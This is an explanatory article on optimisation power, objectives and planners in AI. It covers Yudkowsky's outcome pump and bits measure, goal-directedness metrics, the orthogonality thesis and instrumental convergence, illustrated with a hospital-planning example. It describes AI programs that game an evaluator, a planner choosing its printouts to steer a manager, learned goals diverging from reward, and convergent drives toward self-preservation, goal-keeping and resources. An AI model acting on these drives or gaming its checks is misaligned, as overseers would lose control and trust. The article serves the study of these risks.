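# Optimisation power and objectives in AI systems, and whether a system that only plans is dangerous

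## What an optimiser, an objective and a planner are

An optimiser is a system that searches through a set of possibilities for ones that score well by some measure, which is called its objective. A route finder searches through roads for a short journey, and a chess program searches through moves for a winning position. How strongly a system searches is distinct from what it searches for, and AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have argued about the relation between the two since the 2000s. Much of this debate concerns systems that take no action themselves, such as a program that only writes plans. How dangerous such a program is depends on how it arrives at its plans and on what people do with them, though it may seem harmless compared with one that carries them out.

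### The parts of a planner

Automated planning has been a branch of AI since at least the early 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from its textbooks. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) describes planning as a search over options that relies on a model to predict what actions would lead to. The safety literature usually calls this a world model. LaValle's *Planning Algorithms* lists other ingredients, including a starting state, a set of actions that change the state, and a criterion that encodes the desired outcome. The criterion can be a goal, in which case any plan that reaches it will do, or a quantity to maximise. "Objective" in this debate usually means the quantity. A plan may be a fixed list of actions, or a rule that gives an action for each state that might arise.

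A planner combines these parts as follows. It takes a situation *s* and a set *P* of candidate plans. For each plan *p* the world model *M* predicts an outcome, *M*(*s*, *p*). The objective *U* turns that outcome into a number, and the search returns the plan with the highest number:

chosen plan = the *p* in *P* that maximises *U*(*M*(*s*, *p*))

The formula contains no step in which anyone carries out the plan.

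Take an imaginary hospital with 5,000 people waiting for surgery. Its managers face ten yes-or-no decisions for the next six months: whether to operate on Saturdays, whether to keep the evening clinics open, whether to send cataract patients to a neighbouring hospital, and seven more of the same kind. Ten such decisions combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, and each combination is a candidate plan. A planning program holds all 1,024, predicts the effect of each with its world model, and picks the one that shortens the waiting list most. Three of the candidates look like this:

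| Plan | Predicted waiting list after six months | Predicted overtime, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| A: operate on Saturdays, keep evening clinics | 3,900 | 2,600 |
| B: send cataract patients to the neighbouring hospital | 4,300 | 700 |
| C: no Saturday operations, close evening clinics | 5,400 | 150 |

Suppose that, of the 1,024 plans, plan A leaves the shortest waiting list and plan C needs the least overtime. The objective is one line of the program, `score = -waiting_list`, so the program prints plan A. A manager with a budget problem changes that line to `score = -overtime`. The program goes through the same plans with the same predictions but now prints plan C, under which the waiting list grows by 400 patients. The line can just as easily combine the two goals. If an hour of overtime counts as much as half a waiting patient, plan B scores higher than both A and C.

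If the score is the waiting list again, changing the search can still change which plan the program chooses. A version that examines only 64 of the 1,024 plans may miss plan A and choose one with a list of 4,250. A more thorough version considers ten further decisions, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 plans. These include the original 1,024, with "no" for every new decision, so the best score cannot get worse and will usually improve. With sixty decisions there would be more than 10^18 plans, far too many to predict the results one by one. LaValle notes that the set of possible states is usually much too large for a program to represent explicitly. Practical planners therefore examine a small part of the possibilities and use rules of thumb about where good plans lie. Better rules make the search stronger without changing the objective.

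The search looks for a high predicted score, so the program prints plan A even if the world model is wrong about Saturdays. The score also counts only the names on the list, so a plan that simply removed patients from the list would score well.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches for things that score high on an objective which the system itself represents explicitly. Planning algorithms fit this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably but is not an optimiser, because it does no searching. The optimiser was the person who looked through possible designs and chose that one. For the same reason, a printed rota on the hospital wall is not an optimiser, even if it keeps the waiting list short for years.

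### From planner to agent

LaValle describes a planner narrowly, as a machine or human that "simply constructs a plan". Someone can then execute the plan, refine it into a better one, or use it as a single step in a larger plan. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions in its actual situation and carries them out. Ghallab and his co-authors distinguish planning from acting by the use of feedback. Planning is an open-loop process that looks ahead using predictions, while acting is a closed loop in which the observed effects of each step inform the next decision.

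The hospital planner's owners can turn it into an agent simply by connecting it to the rota and booking systems. On Monday it makes the first week's changes, and the following Monday it reads the real waiting list and plans again from there. Ghallab and colleagues use the term "receding horizon" for this cycle of planning some way ahead, acting, observing and replanning. The search and the objective stay the same, but the agent also needs a model of how to carry out each action. The planner can treat "operate on Saturdays" as one item with a predicted effect, but the agent's model must cover which staff to book, in what order, and what to do when the anaesthetist falls ill. Ghallab and colleagues call models of what an action achieves descriptive, and models of how to perform it operational.

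*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Under this definition, a system that merely generates plans is not an agentic planner, but a system that can only answer questions may be one. In the hospital example, the program scores each plan by what would follow if the hospital carried it out. Another program could score each possible printout by what would follow from printing it, including how the manager would react to reading it. Both programs only print, but the second chooses its output to bring something about in the real hospital, so printing is its action. The manager might have trouble telling from the printouts alone which program she had.

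The first program can also plan for a hospital that does not exist if its user types in an invented set of wards, staff and patients. A hypothetical planner takes a described situation and a goal, returns a plan for that situation, and does nothing else.

Agency also comes in degrees. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan interviews Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, and summarises his picture of agency as a set of sliders, including the tendency to plan, the choice of actions by their consequences, coherence and flexibility. The connected hospital program would be high on planning and low on flexibility, since it handles only ten decisions.

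### Systems whose objective nobody wrote down

The manager could change the hospital program's objective because a programmer had written it as a line of code. Most current AI systems have no such line. Developers make them by deep learning, in which a model learns a task from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight.

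Training sets the weights. Developers choose a loss, a formula whose value is high when the network's output is wrong. Gradient descent then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples. For example, a network with a single weight *w* might predict how many operations a hospital will need by multiplying the number of referrals by *w*. With *w* = 2 and 100 referrals, it predicts 200. The true figure is 250, so the squared error is 2,500. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (200 − 250) × 100 = −10,000, so *w* should increase. With a step size of 0.00001, *w* becomes 2.1, the prediction becomes 210 and the squared error falls to 1,600. Large networks do the same for billions of weights at once. Hubinger and colleagues count the training procedure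 as an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well on an objective that developers wrote down. The trained network is separate from this procedure and may not search at all.

Reinforcement learning trains a network with a reward instead of a correct answer. The network, called a policy, chooses actions in an environment, and a reward function scores what happens. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that brought more reward than usual more probable. If a policy opens the operating theatres on Saturdays in 30% of its trials, and those trials receive more reward than the rest, an update may raise that to 31%. In "model-free" methods, no part of the design predicts the results of an action. Other designs include planning. MuZero, a game-playing system, learns a model of its game and uses it to plan moves, and Carlsmith counts MuZero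 as an agentic planner.

A language model is a network trained on a very large body of writing to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To produce text, the system draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Developers then train the model further. According to the timeline in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer, turned raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT between 2022 and 2024. From 2024 developers also used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, and models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and check their own work. This resembles search conducted in text, but a language model asked for a hospital plan has no visible list of 1,024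 candidates and no visible score. An engineer who wants a different objective can reword the request or retrain the model, but neither is the same as editing a line of code.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple thought experiment to show what can go wrong. Developers train a network to find its way through mazes and reward it for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the network may then navigate skilfully to the red objects. The developers wrote the reward but not the goal that the network learned to steer towards. The example assumes that the network steers towards anything at all.

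Researchers disagree about what it would take for a network to have a goal. The 2019 definition requires an explicit objective inside the system, so behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is an optimiser. This definition is easy to apply to the hospital program, whose code anyone can read, but hard to apply to a network with billions of unlabelled weights. Carlsmith drops the requirement for an explicit objective and asks only that a system's workings be close enough to planning for people to predict its behaviour on that basis. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) propose a definition between these two in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. On their definition, a policy has internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it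 predicts will lead to some favoured outcomes. These representations may be spread across the weights. The three wrote that it was an open question how far existing networks met the definition.

Some recent systems put a trained network inside a program with a written objective. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of computer programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, a language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the variants. The higher-scoring variants are then altered in the next round. In the mathematical experiments of *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the scoring code stayed fixed while the system rewrote only one marked block. The objective is as clearly separated as in the hospital program, which makes it easy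 to edit, but users still had trouble getting it right. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. Some candidate programs earned high scores by returning an unexpected type of value that the evaluation function mishandled.

### Three questions

The debate depends on three questions, which people often treat as one: whether capability and goal can vary independently, whether a system that only outputs plans is safe, and whether anyone can give a capable system a goal of their choosing.

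In the hospital program, capability and goal can vary independently because the search and the score are separate pieces of code. For a trained network, this claim needs an argument, because one training process shapes both. If the argument succeeds, a very capable system could have a benign goal or a dreadful one, but developers would still not know how to get the benign one. If great capability instead always brought one particular goal with it, developers could not choose another, so this result would matter more for the choice of goals. Neither result would show whether printed plans are dangerous when people follow them.

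The safety of a system that only outputs plans depends on what the plans contain, who reads them and whether anyone checks them before acting. The hospital's planner might be safe because two managers check every page. That would not show that engineers could train a network to run the booking system and have it pursue shorter waiting lists, rather than something that merely coincided with shorter lists in training. The planner could also be unsafe even if its objective is exactly the one the managers typed in, because its plans could cause a harmful side effect that the score left out.

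Ngo told Filan that the fundamental problem in pointing a system at a goal is what signal points an AI towards human preferences at all. He also remarked that training algorithms design these systems more than people do. Being able to point a system at a chosen goal would be a large achievement, but it would not make every plan safe to follow. A planner aimed perfectly at the waiting list would still ignore whatever the manager forgot to mention, and a malicious user could aim it just as well. It also would not prove that any goal can be combined with any level of capability, since developers might succeed only for a few goals, at the levels of capability they had tried.

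## Optimisation defined without a mind, from 2002

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal workings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI safety, had earlier defined optimisation only by its results. In his sense, a process optimises to the extent that it limits the future to a small share of the possible outcomes, whether or not it has a mind or a plan.

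### The outcome pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses an imaginary device, the outcome pump, to separate optimisation from thinking. The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its user specifies "heads" and flips a coin, the user will see heads, even though the pump has no beliefs and doesn't compare options.

The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, the chance of each outcome becomes proportional to

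ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. The pump does not take instructions in English, so he picks out her body with its scanner and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has a "regret button", and any future in which someone presses it is almost certain to be reset. But a burning beam kills the user before he can reach it. In another version, he adds a rule against scattering the building, and his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

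Suppose, using invented figures, that firefighters would carry the mother 20 metres from the centre with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that an explosion would throw her 60 metres with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Ordinarily, the rescue is 100 times as likely as the explosion. If the user's settings let the 60-metre outcome escape a reset a million times as often as the 20-metre one, the explosion becomes 10,000 times as likely as the rescue. The rescue would remain more likely if the settings favoured the 60-metre outcome by a factor of less than 100.

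Yudkowsky argued that "get my mother out" sounds safe to people only because they never consider the plans they would find horrifying. He concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality. In May 2024 he added a note objecting to readers who took the story to mean that a superintelligent AI could not understand human values. The story concerns how much information an objective has to contain, and a system could understand all that information without having it as its objective.

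### Why Yudkowsky took the mind out

The pump came from a time-travel story that Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 and 2003 and never published. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls that he had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, because only intelligence can look ahead. The story gave him a third example, a physical effect that narrowed the range of possible outcomes without thinking or evolving. He then saw what all three had in common and called it an optimisation process.

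MIRI published more of the plot in 2021, in a conversation titled *Ngo and Yudkowsky on Alignment Difficulty*. The story's universe had to be consistent, so the events inside a time loop had to lead back to the conditions that started it. The loop killed the people who built the time machine because they would otherwise have stopped the traveller from going back, though nothing in the story wanted them dead. Yudkowsky's recollections are the only public evidence for this history, and he wrote in 2008 that he was no longer sure of the order of events.

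Yudkowsky took the mind out because the word "goal" encourages people to imagine a person, and so to expect that a clever machine will judge its goal foolish or realise that its programmers meant something else. Neither expectation makes sense for an outcome pump. He included himself in this criticism, writing that for six years he had failed to see that his own 1997 design for an AI's goals would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He later used the pump to argue against Ngo's suggestion that a system which only writes plans might be safer.

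Yudkowsky acknowledged in the same conversation that the pump is limited as a model of real machines. A time machine could pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery, but a superintelligence could not do so without rigging the draw. The pump can select any physically possible outcome, whereas a planner is limited by its search and its world model. The thought experiment therefore shows which outcomes an objective favours, but not how close a real system would come to them.

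### Counting optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this. Rank all the possible outcomes, find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take a logarithm:

optimisation power = −log2(share of outcomes ranked at least as high)

Suppose that eight of the hospital's 1,024 plans bring the waiting list down to 4,000 or fewer, and the program picks the eighth-best. The share of plans at least as good as the one it picked is 8/1,024, or 1/128, so the program has exerted 7 bits of optimisation power. Picking plan A, the best, would count as 10 bits. Picking a plan in the exact middle of the ranking would count as 1 bit, and picking the worst would count as none. An outcome pump that guaranteed plan A would also exert 10 bits, without predicting anything.

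A blind search that draws plans at random has a 1 in 128 chance per draw of landing among the top eight, so it needs 128 draws on average to get one. It needs 256 on average to get one of the top four, which is worth 8 bits. The best of *N* random draws from a large set scores about log2 *N* bits (the exact average is roughly 0.8 higher), so each further bit takes twice as many draws. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives a figure of 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million solution, then discusses what "a million random tries" could mean. A million tries would produce such a solution only about 63% of the time, so the phrase cannot mean that they are sure to succeed.

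A better search needs far fewer predictions. Suppose the ten decisions affect the waiting list independently, so their effects add up. The program can predict the result of ten "no"s, switch each decision to "yes" in turn, and keep the switches that help. It finds plan A after 11 predictions, while a blind search would need about a thousand draws to achieve the same 10 bits.

Some readers saw this as a defect. One complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials, and another later suggested separating power, meaning how unlikely the result is, from effort. Yudkowsky had left effort out on purpose, because a problem that one kind of search cannot solve can be trivial for another. He defined intelligence separately, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". An early commenter pointed out that a rich person can also bring about unlikely things. A large number of bits in one domain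 therefore does not show intelligence.

### What the measure leaves open

The number of bits depends on how the plans are ranked. Plan A scored 10 bits when ranked by its effect on the waiting list. If 1,000 of the 1,024 plans need no more overtime than plan A, it scores log2(1,024/1,000), or about 0.03 bits, when ranked by overtime.

It also depends on a baseline, an assumption about what would have happened without the optimiser. Counting all 1,024 plans equally means assuming that the managers would otherwise have tossed a coin for each decision. If experienced managers would have done at least as well as the eighth-best plan one time in four, reaching that plan counts as 2 bits instead of 7. Yudkowsky thought people make this kind of adjustment without noticing. They give a machine little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it.

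Someone also has to decide which possibilities to count. If the programmer added 1,024 plans too bad for any manager to consider, the value of the eighth-best plan would rise to 8 bits, even though the search had not improved.

A ranking invented after the event can make anything look highly optimised. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence, and somebody declares that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, the result counts as 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky's answer was that the idea of an optimiser is justified only if it makes events easier to describe. Writing down the supposed favourite sequence takes 30 bits, so nothing is gained. Treating the hospital program as an optimiser does make its behaviour easier to describe, because one line of code predicts its choice for any new set of patients.

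Two commenters on *My Naturalistic Awakening* discussed a similar problem with utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how good it is. One, Roko, described a program that alternates forever between outputting A and B, and said that it maximised nothing. The other replied that it maximised a utility function that assigns 1 to alternating and 0 to anything else. Roko answered that if utility can depend on the whole history of events, every agent trivially maximises something.

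The bits are also weaker evidence of an optimiser than they may seem. Yudkowsky presented them as a measure of how surprising a result would be if no optimiser were present. A commenter objected that the likelihood of the result if an optimiser were present matters just as much. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was present.

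### Bottle caps, livers and missiles

Filan raised a different objection in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). Under many definitions, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. By that test, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water that stays in the bottle. Yudkowsky can exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is simpler than any description of it as an optimiser. Filan's second example, his own liver, is harder to exclude because it is complicated. Without it he could not earn money, so his bank balance would be far lower, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

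Filan wanted a definition that would let engineers tell from a program's code, before running it, whether it was an optimiser. He worried that a trained network might contain an optimiser nobody had intended. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no such definition existed.

The test can also miss real optimisers, as Filan argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. For example, the hospital might keep a backup program that starts only if the main one fails and then prints the same plan. Removing the main program would make no difference to the waiting list, so the main program does not count as an optimiser under the test, even though it does all the searching.

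Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that people were using "optimisation" for two different activities. In selection, a process can try any candidate, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final choice. In control, a system follows a single path, and each decision changes what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile is a controller because it flies one route and gets no feedback on the others. Measuring optimisation in bits is fairly objective for selection, where the candidates and their scores are given, but for control somebody has to imagine the paths that the system did not take.

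The hospital program selects among 1,024 plans. When its owners connect it to the booking system, it becomes a controller with a selection process inside. Suppose it chooses plan A and predicts a waiting list of 3,900, but Saturday operations help less than its world model predicted, and the real list is 4,700. The program scores 10 bits as a selector, but only 2 bits as a controller if 256 of the plans would really have led to a list of 4,700 or fewer. Nobody can verify the figure of 256, since the hospital can try only one plan in those six months.

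Demski did not want to reserve the word "optimisation" for selection, as Hubinger and colleagues had. Plants achieve complicated things in varied surroundings without visible search, and a powerful AI system might do the same. Such a system could pursue the wrong thing and cause severe harm, though not by working out a plan to deceive people. He did not think selection had a sharp boundary. Natural selection tries many candidates, but in the real world, where every trial has consequences. He ended the post "somewhat confused" about the issue.

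*The Ground of Optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by how a system responds to disturbance. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of states, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if it is disturbed on the way. A bottle cap fails this test because it does not put spilled water back, and a liver does not count as optimising a bank balance because it does nothing to refill an empty account. The connected hospital program passes because it replans when an anaesthetist falls ill. The definition is very broad, since a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also passes.

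Flint's definition applies to a whole system and does not require anyone to separate the optimiser from the thing it optimises. A program that only prints plans cannot shorten a waiting list by itself, but the program and the managers who follow its plans may together form an optimising system that does. Flint also asked whether a small change could redirect a system towards a different target, a property he called retargetability. The hospital program is highly retargetable, since editing one line is enough to change its target. Applying the definition still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the target set, the basin and the disturbances that count.

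### From rankings to utilities

The bits measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are only three plans, equally likely by default, which leave waiting lists of 3,900, 3,910 and 5,400. The middle plan scores log2(3/2), or 0.58 bits. It would score the same if its list were 5,390, almost as long as the worst plan's.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that accounts for these differences. They began by extending Yudkowsky's measure to actions with uncertain results. An action's optimisation power is the average number of bits across its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an action leads to a 10-bit outcome half the time and a 2-bit outcome otherwise, its power is 6 bits.

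Using utilities instead of a ranking proved harder. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a sensible measure should not depend on either. The two authors tried measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. This solved the problem of units, but a catastrophe with zero probability could then change the scores of real outcomes.

They also examined a proposal by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, which turns a utility function into a probability distribution. Each outcome gets a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so an extra unit of utility is worth one bit. Plan A's reduction of the waiting list from 5,000 to 3,900 is worth 11 bits more than no reduction if utility is measured in hundreds of patients, and 1,100 bits more if it is measured in single patients. They ended the post without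 finding a measure that satisfied them.

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that a default distribution could be objective. One imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing the first would count as vastly more bits of optimisation. The same commenter noted that a taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, so a person's optimisation power may depend largely on where they are. A defender of the measure replied that it was always supposed to depend on what an observer expects.

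### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps, in predicting a system's choices, to assume that the system is pursuing a particular utility function, rather than how good the results are. They called their measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is highest when every option is equally likely.

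The calculation begins with a utility function and a model of how the system's choices affect it. For each level of average utility that a decision-maker could achieve, there is a most random way of achieving it. For a single choice among *n* options, this gives each option *d* a probability proportional to

2^(β × *U*(*d*))

where *U*(*d*) is the expected utility of the option and β says how strongly utility influences the choice. With β at zero, every option is equally likely. As β rises, the better options become more likely, until the best one is almost certain. Using the most random version means that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its pursuit of *U* with a certain degree of success.

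The next step is to compare these predictions with what the system does. The score for each choice the system makes is the logarithm of the choice's predicted probability minus the logarithm of 1/*n*, its probability under random guessing. The system's goal-directedness towards *U* is the average score over its behaviour, at the value of β that makes this average highest.

Suppose the hospital program chooses between two booking schedules every week, and picks the one that shortens the waiting list more 80% of the time. Three values of β give these results:

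| Predicted chance of the better schedule | Average gain over guessing, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.08 |

The best prediction is 80%, so the program's goal-directedness towards a shorter list is 0.28 bits. A program that always picked the better schedule would score 1 bit, the most possible with two options. If both schedules led to the same waiting list, every value of β would predict an even split and the score would be zero. Counting patients in hundreds instead of individually doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. Adding an imaginary catastrophe that no choice can bring about doesn't change it either.

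The measure still needs a utility function to test. One can also search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. But if the family is broad enough, Roko's problem returns, because any fixed behaviour gets the top score for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. A high score is informative only if someone specified the utility function in advance or kept the family small. The score also depends on the list of options, as Yudkowsky's bits did, because the measure uses random guessing among them as its baseline.

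Everitt and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measuring how much of its ability a language model used to pursue a given goal. The tasks required information gathering, mental effort and plan execution. They estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, then compared its performance on the full task with what those abilities should have made possible.

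For example, a model that has to build a tall tower from blocks of unknown height should measure each block several times if the measurements are unreliable. Suppose random choices would produce a 40-centimetre tower and the model's performance on the subtasks implies it could reach 80. If it builds a 70-centimetre tower, it has achieved three quarters of the improvement it was capable of. A less able model that could reach only 60 centimetres, and did, would have used all of its ability despite building a shorter tower.

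Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. Motivational prompts had only a moderate effect. These results depend on estimates of the models' abilities. If combining the subtasks is itself difficult, a model that uses its full ability will appear not to. The study covers only models available by early 2025, and developers have since trained newer models much more heavily on long tasks.

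## The claim that any goal can go with any capability, from 2008

Everitt and colleagues gave each model its goal. An older question is whether a system's abilities limit the goals it could have. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to behave alike in some ways. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed that idea and also argued that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.

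### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, along which possible agents can vary freely. He called this claim the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In his examples, an extremely intelligent machine might have no goal except to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

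Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. It does not include the ability to tell good goals from bad ones. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but such a man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom treated morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to understand them.

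The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts would never by itself give a machine a new goal. Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume's view. He thought it would hold if a machine could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever motivation its beliefs produced.

### Possible, easy or separable

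People have used the thesis to support three different claims: that minds with any combination of goal and capability are possible, that they are all equally easy to build, and that goal and capability are separate parts of the systems developers train. Bostrom argued only for the first. In a footnote he warned that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligence. He also rejected the second claim, because he expected a machine that calculates pi to be easier to build than one with human values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a "switcheroo" in which writers defend the theoretical possibility but then rely on a stronger claim, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

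Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gave the fullest early defence in *General purpose intelligence* (2013). He argued for a somewhat narrower version of the claim in three steps. First, he considered superintelligent agents that could exist in principle. One is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation, but its definition works with essentially any reward. Armstrong argued that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too. Second, he argued that if people can build AI of human ability at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Third, he argued that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or through other machines.

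Discussion of Armstrong's post *Arguing orthogonality published form* covered a thought experiment in which a powerful being asks a group of agents to design an algorithm, promising great rewards for success and destruction for failure. Nobody will ever run the algorithm, so the designers have no moral reason to refuse. If the being asks for an algorithm that pursues some horrible goal efficiently, anyone who thinks an intelligent system couldn't have that goal has to explain why brilliant and willing designers would fail. In an online draft of his paper, Armstrong wrote that the paper would succeed if people who expect a clever AI to work out the right morality had to argue for that view instead of assuming it.

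These arguments make a good case that such minds are possible. They give much weaker support to the claim about separate parts, because they start from designs that already have a place to write the goal, which the hospital program has and most trained networks lack. Suppose developers train one network to shorten waiting lists and another to reduce overtime, and both become very capable. The pair would fit the orthogonality thesis even if no engineer could turn one into the other without retraining it from scratch. The thesis therefore does not show that anyone can produce what Nate Soares later called aimable cognition, capable thinking that people can direct at a goal they choose.

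### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

The best-known philosophical objection concerns the meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examined an argument whose premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control. They contended that the claim about losing control requires "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, while the orthogonality thesis requires it to mean instrumental intelligence. If so, the two premises are about different things and the conclusion does not follow. If both use the word in the same sense, at least one is false.

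The disagreement is over whether general intelligence includes thinking about which goals are worth having. A good hospital manager told to shorten the waiting list will eventually ask whether a short list is worth having if the patients do worse. On the view that general intelligence includes this kind of thinking, a machine that could outmanoeuvre all of humanity could ask the same kind of question, and it is doubtful that it would then go on counting sand.

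Bostrom's definition suggests a reply: to escape human control, a machine would have to predict what people will do and plan around them, and both are instrumental skills. It could also think about goals, including its own, as facts that help with prediction. A swindler may understand honesty very well in this way, because he needs to know what his victims will trust. Reflection on goals protects people only if it tends to improve the machine's goals, which is possible under the orthogonality thesis but not guaranteed. The reply does not prove that instrumental skill would be enough to take control. Müller and Cannon themselves accepted that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

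David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, recasts the objection as a challenge about evidence. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls it the wise fool problem. Many arguments assume an agent wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to represent the reasons against doing so, although existing language models reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. In a small test described in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is evidence that a model can recognise a terrible plan when a user describes it, but weaker evidence about which considerations would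 guide a system's choices over a long task when nobody has pointed out the moral question.

### Why different goals can favour the same means

Omohundro's idea offered a way to predict some of a machine's behaviour even if it could have almost any goal. He argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which Bostrom quotes him as defining as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, because not filing causes trouble that would get in the way, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

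Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- staying in existence, since an agent can do more for its goal if it is still there to act
- keeping its present final goals, since an agent with other goals will stop working for these
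- improving its own reasoning and knowledge
- better technology
- more resources, such as energy, matter and computing time

Bostrom attached conditions to all of these instrumental goals. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much knowledge of its own. Software that can copy itself may place little value on the survival of any single copy. An agent may change its goals deliberately, for instance to make its promises believable to others. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent with poor technology or strong competitors. However, Bostrom expected further resources to become so easy to acquire for a superintelligence without rivals that even modest goals would favour taking more. A machine that only has to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine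 will continue as long as checking has any value and uses up nothing else it values.

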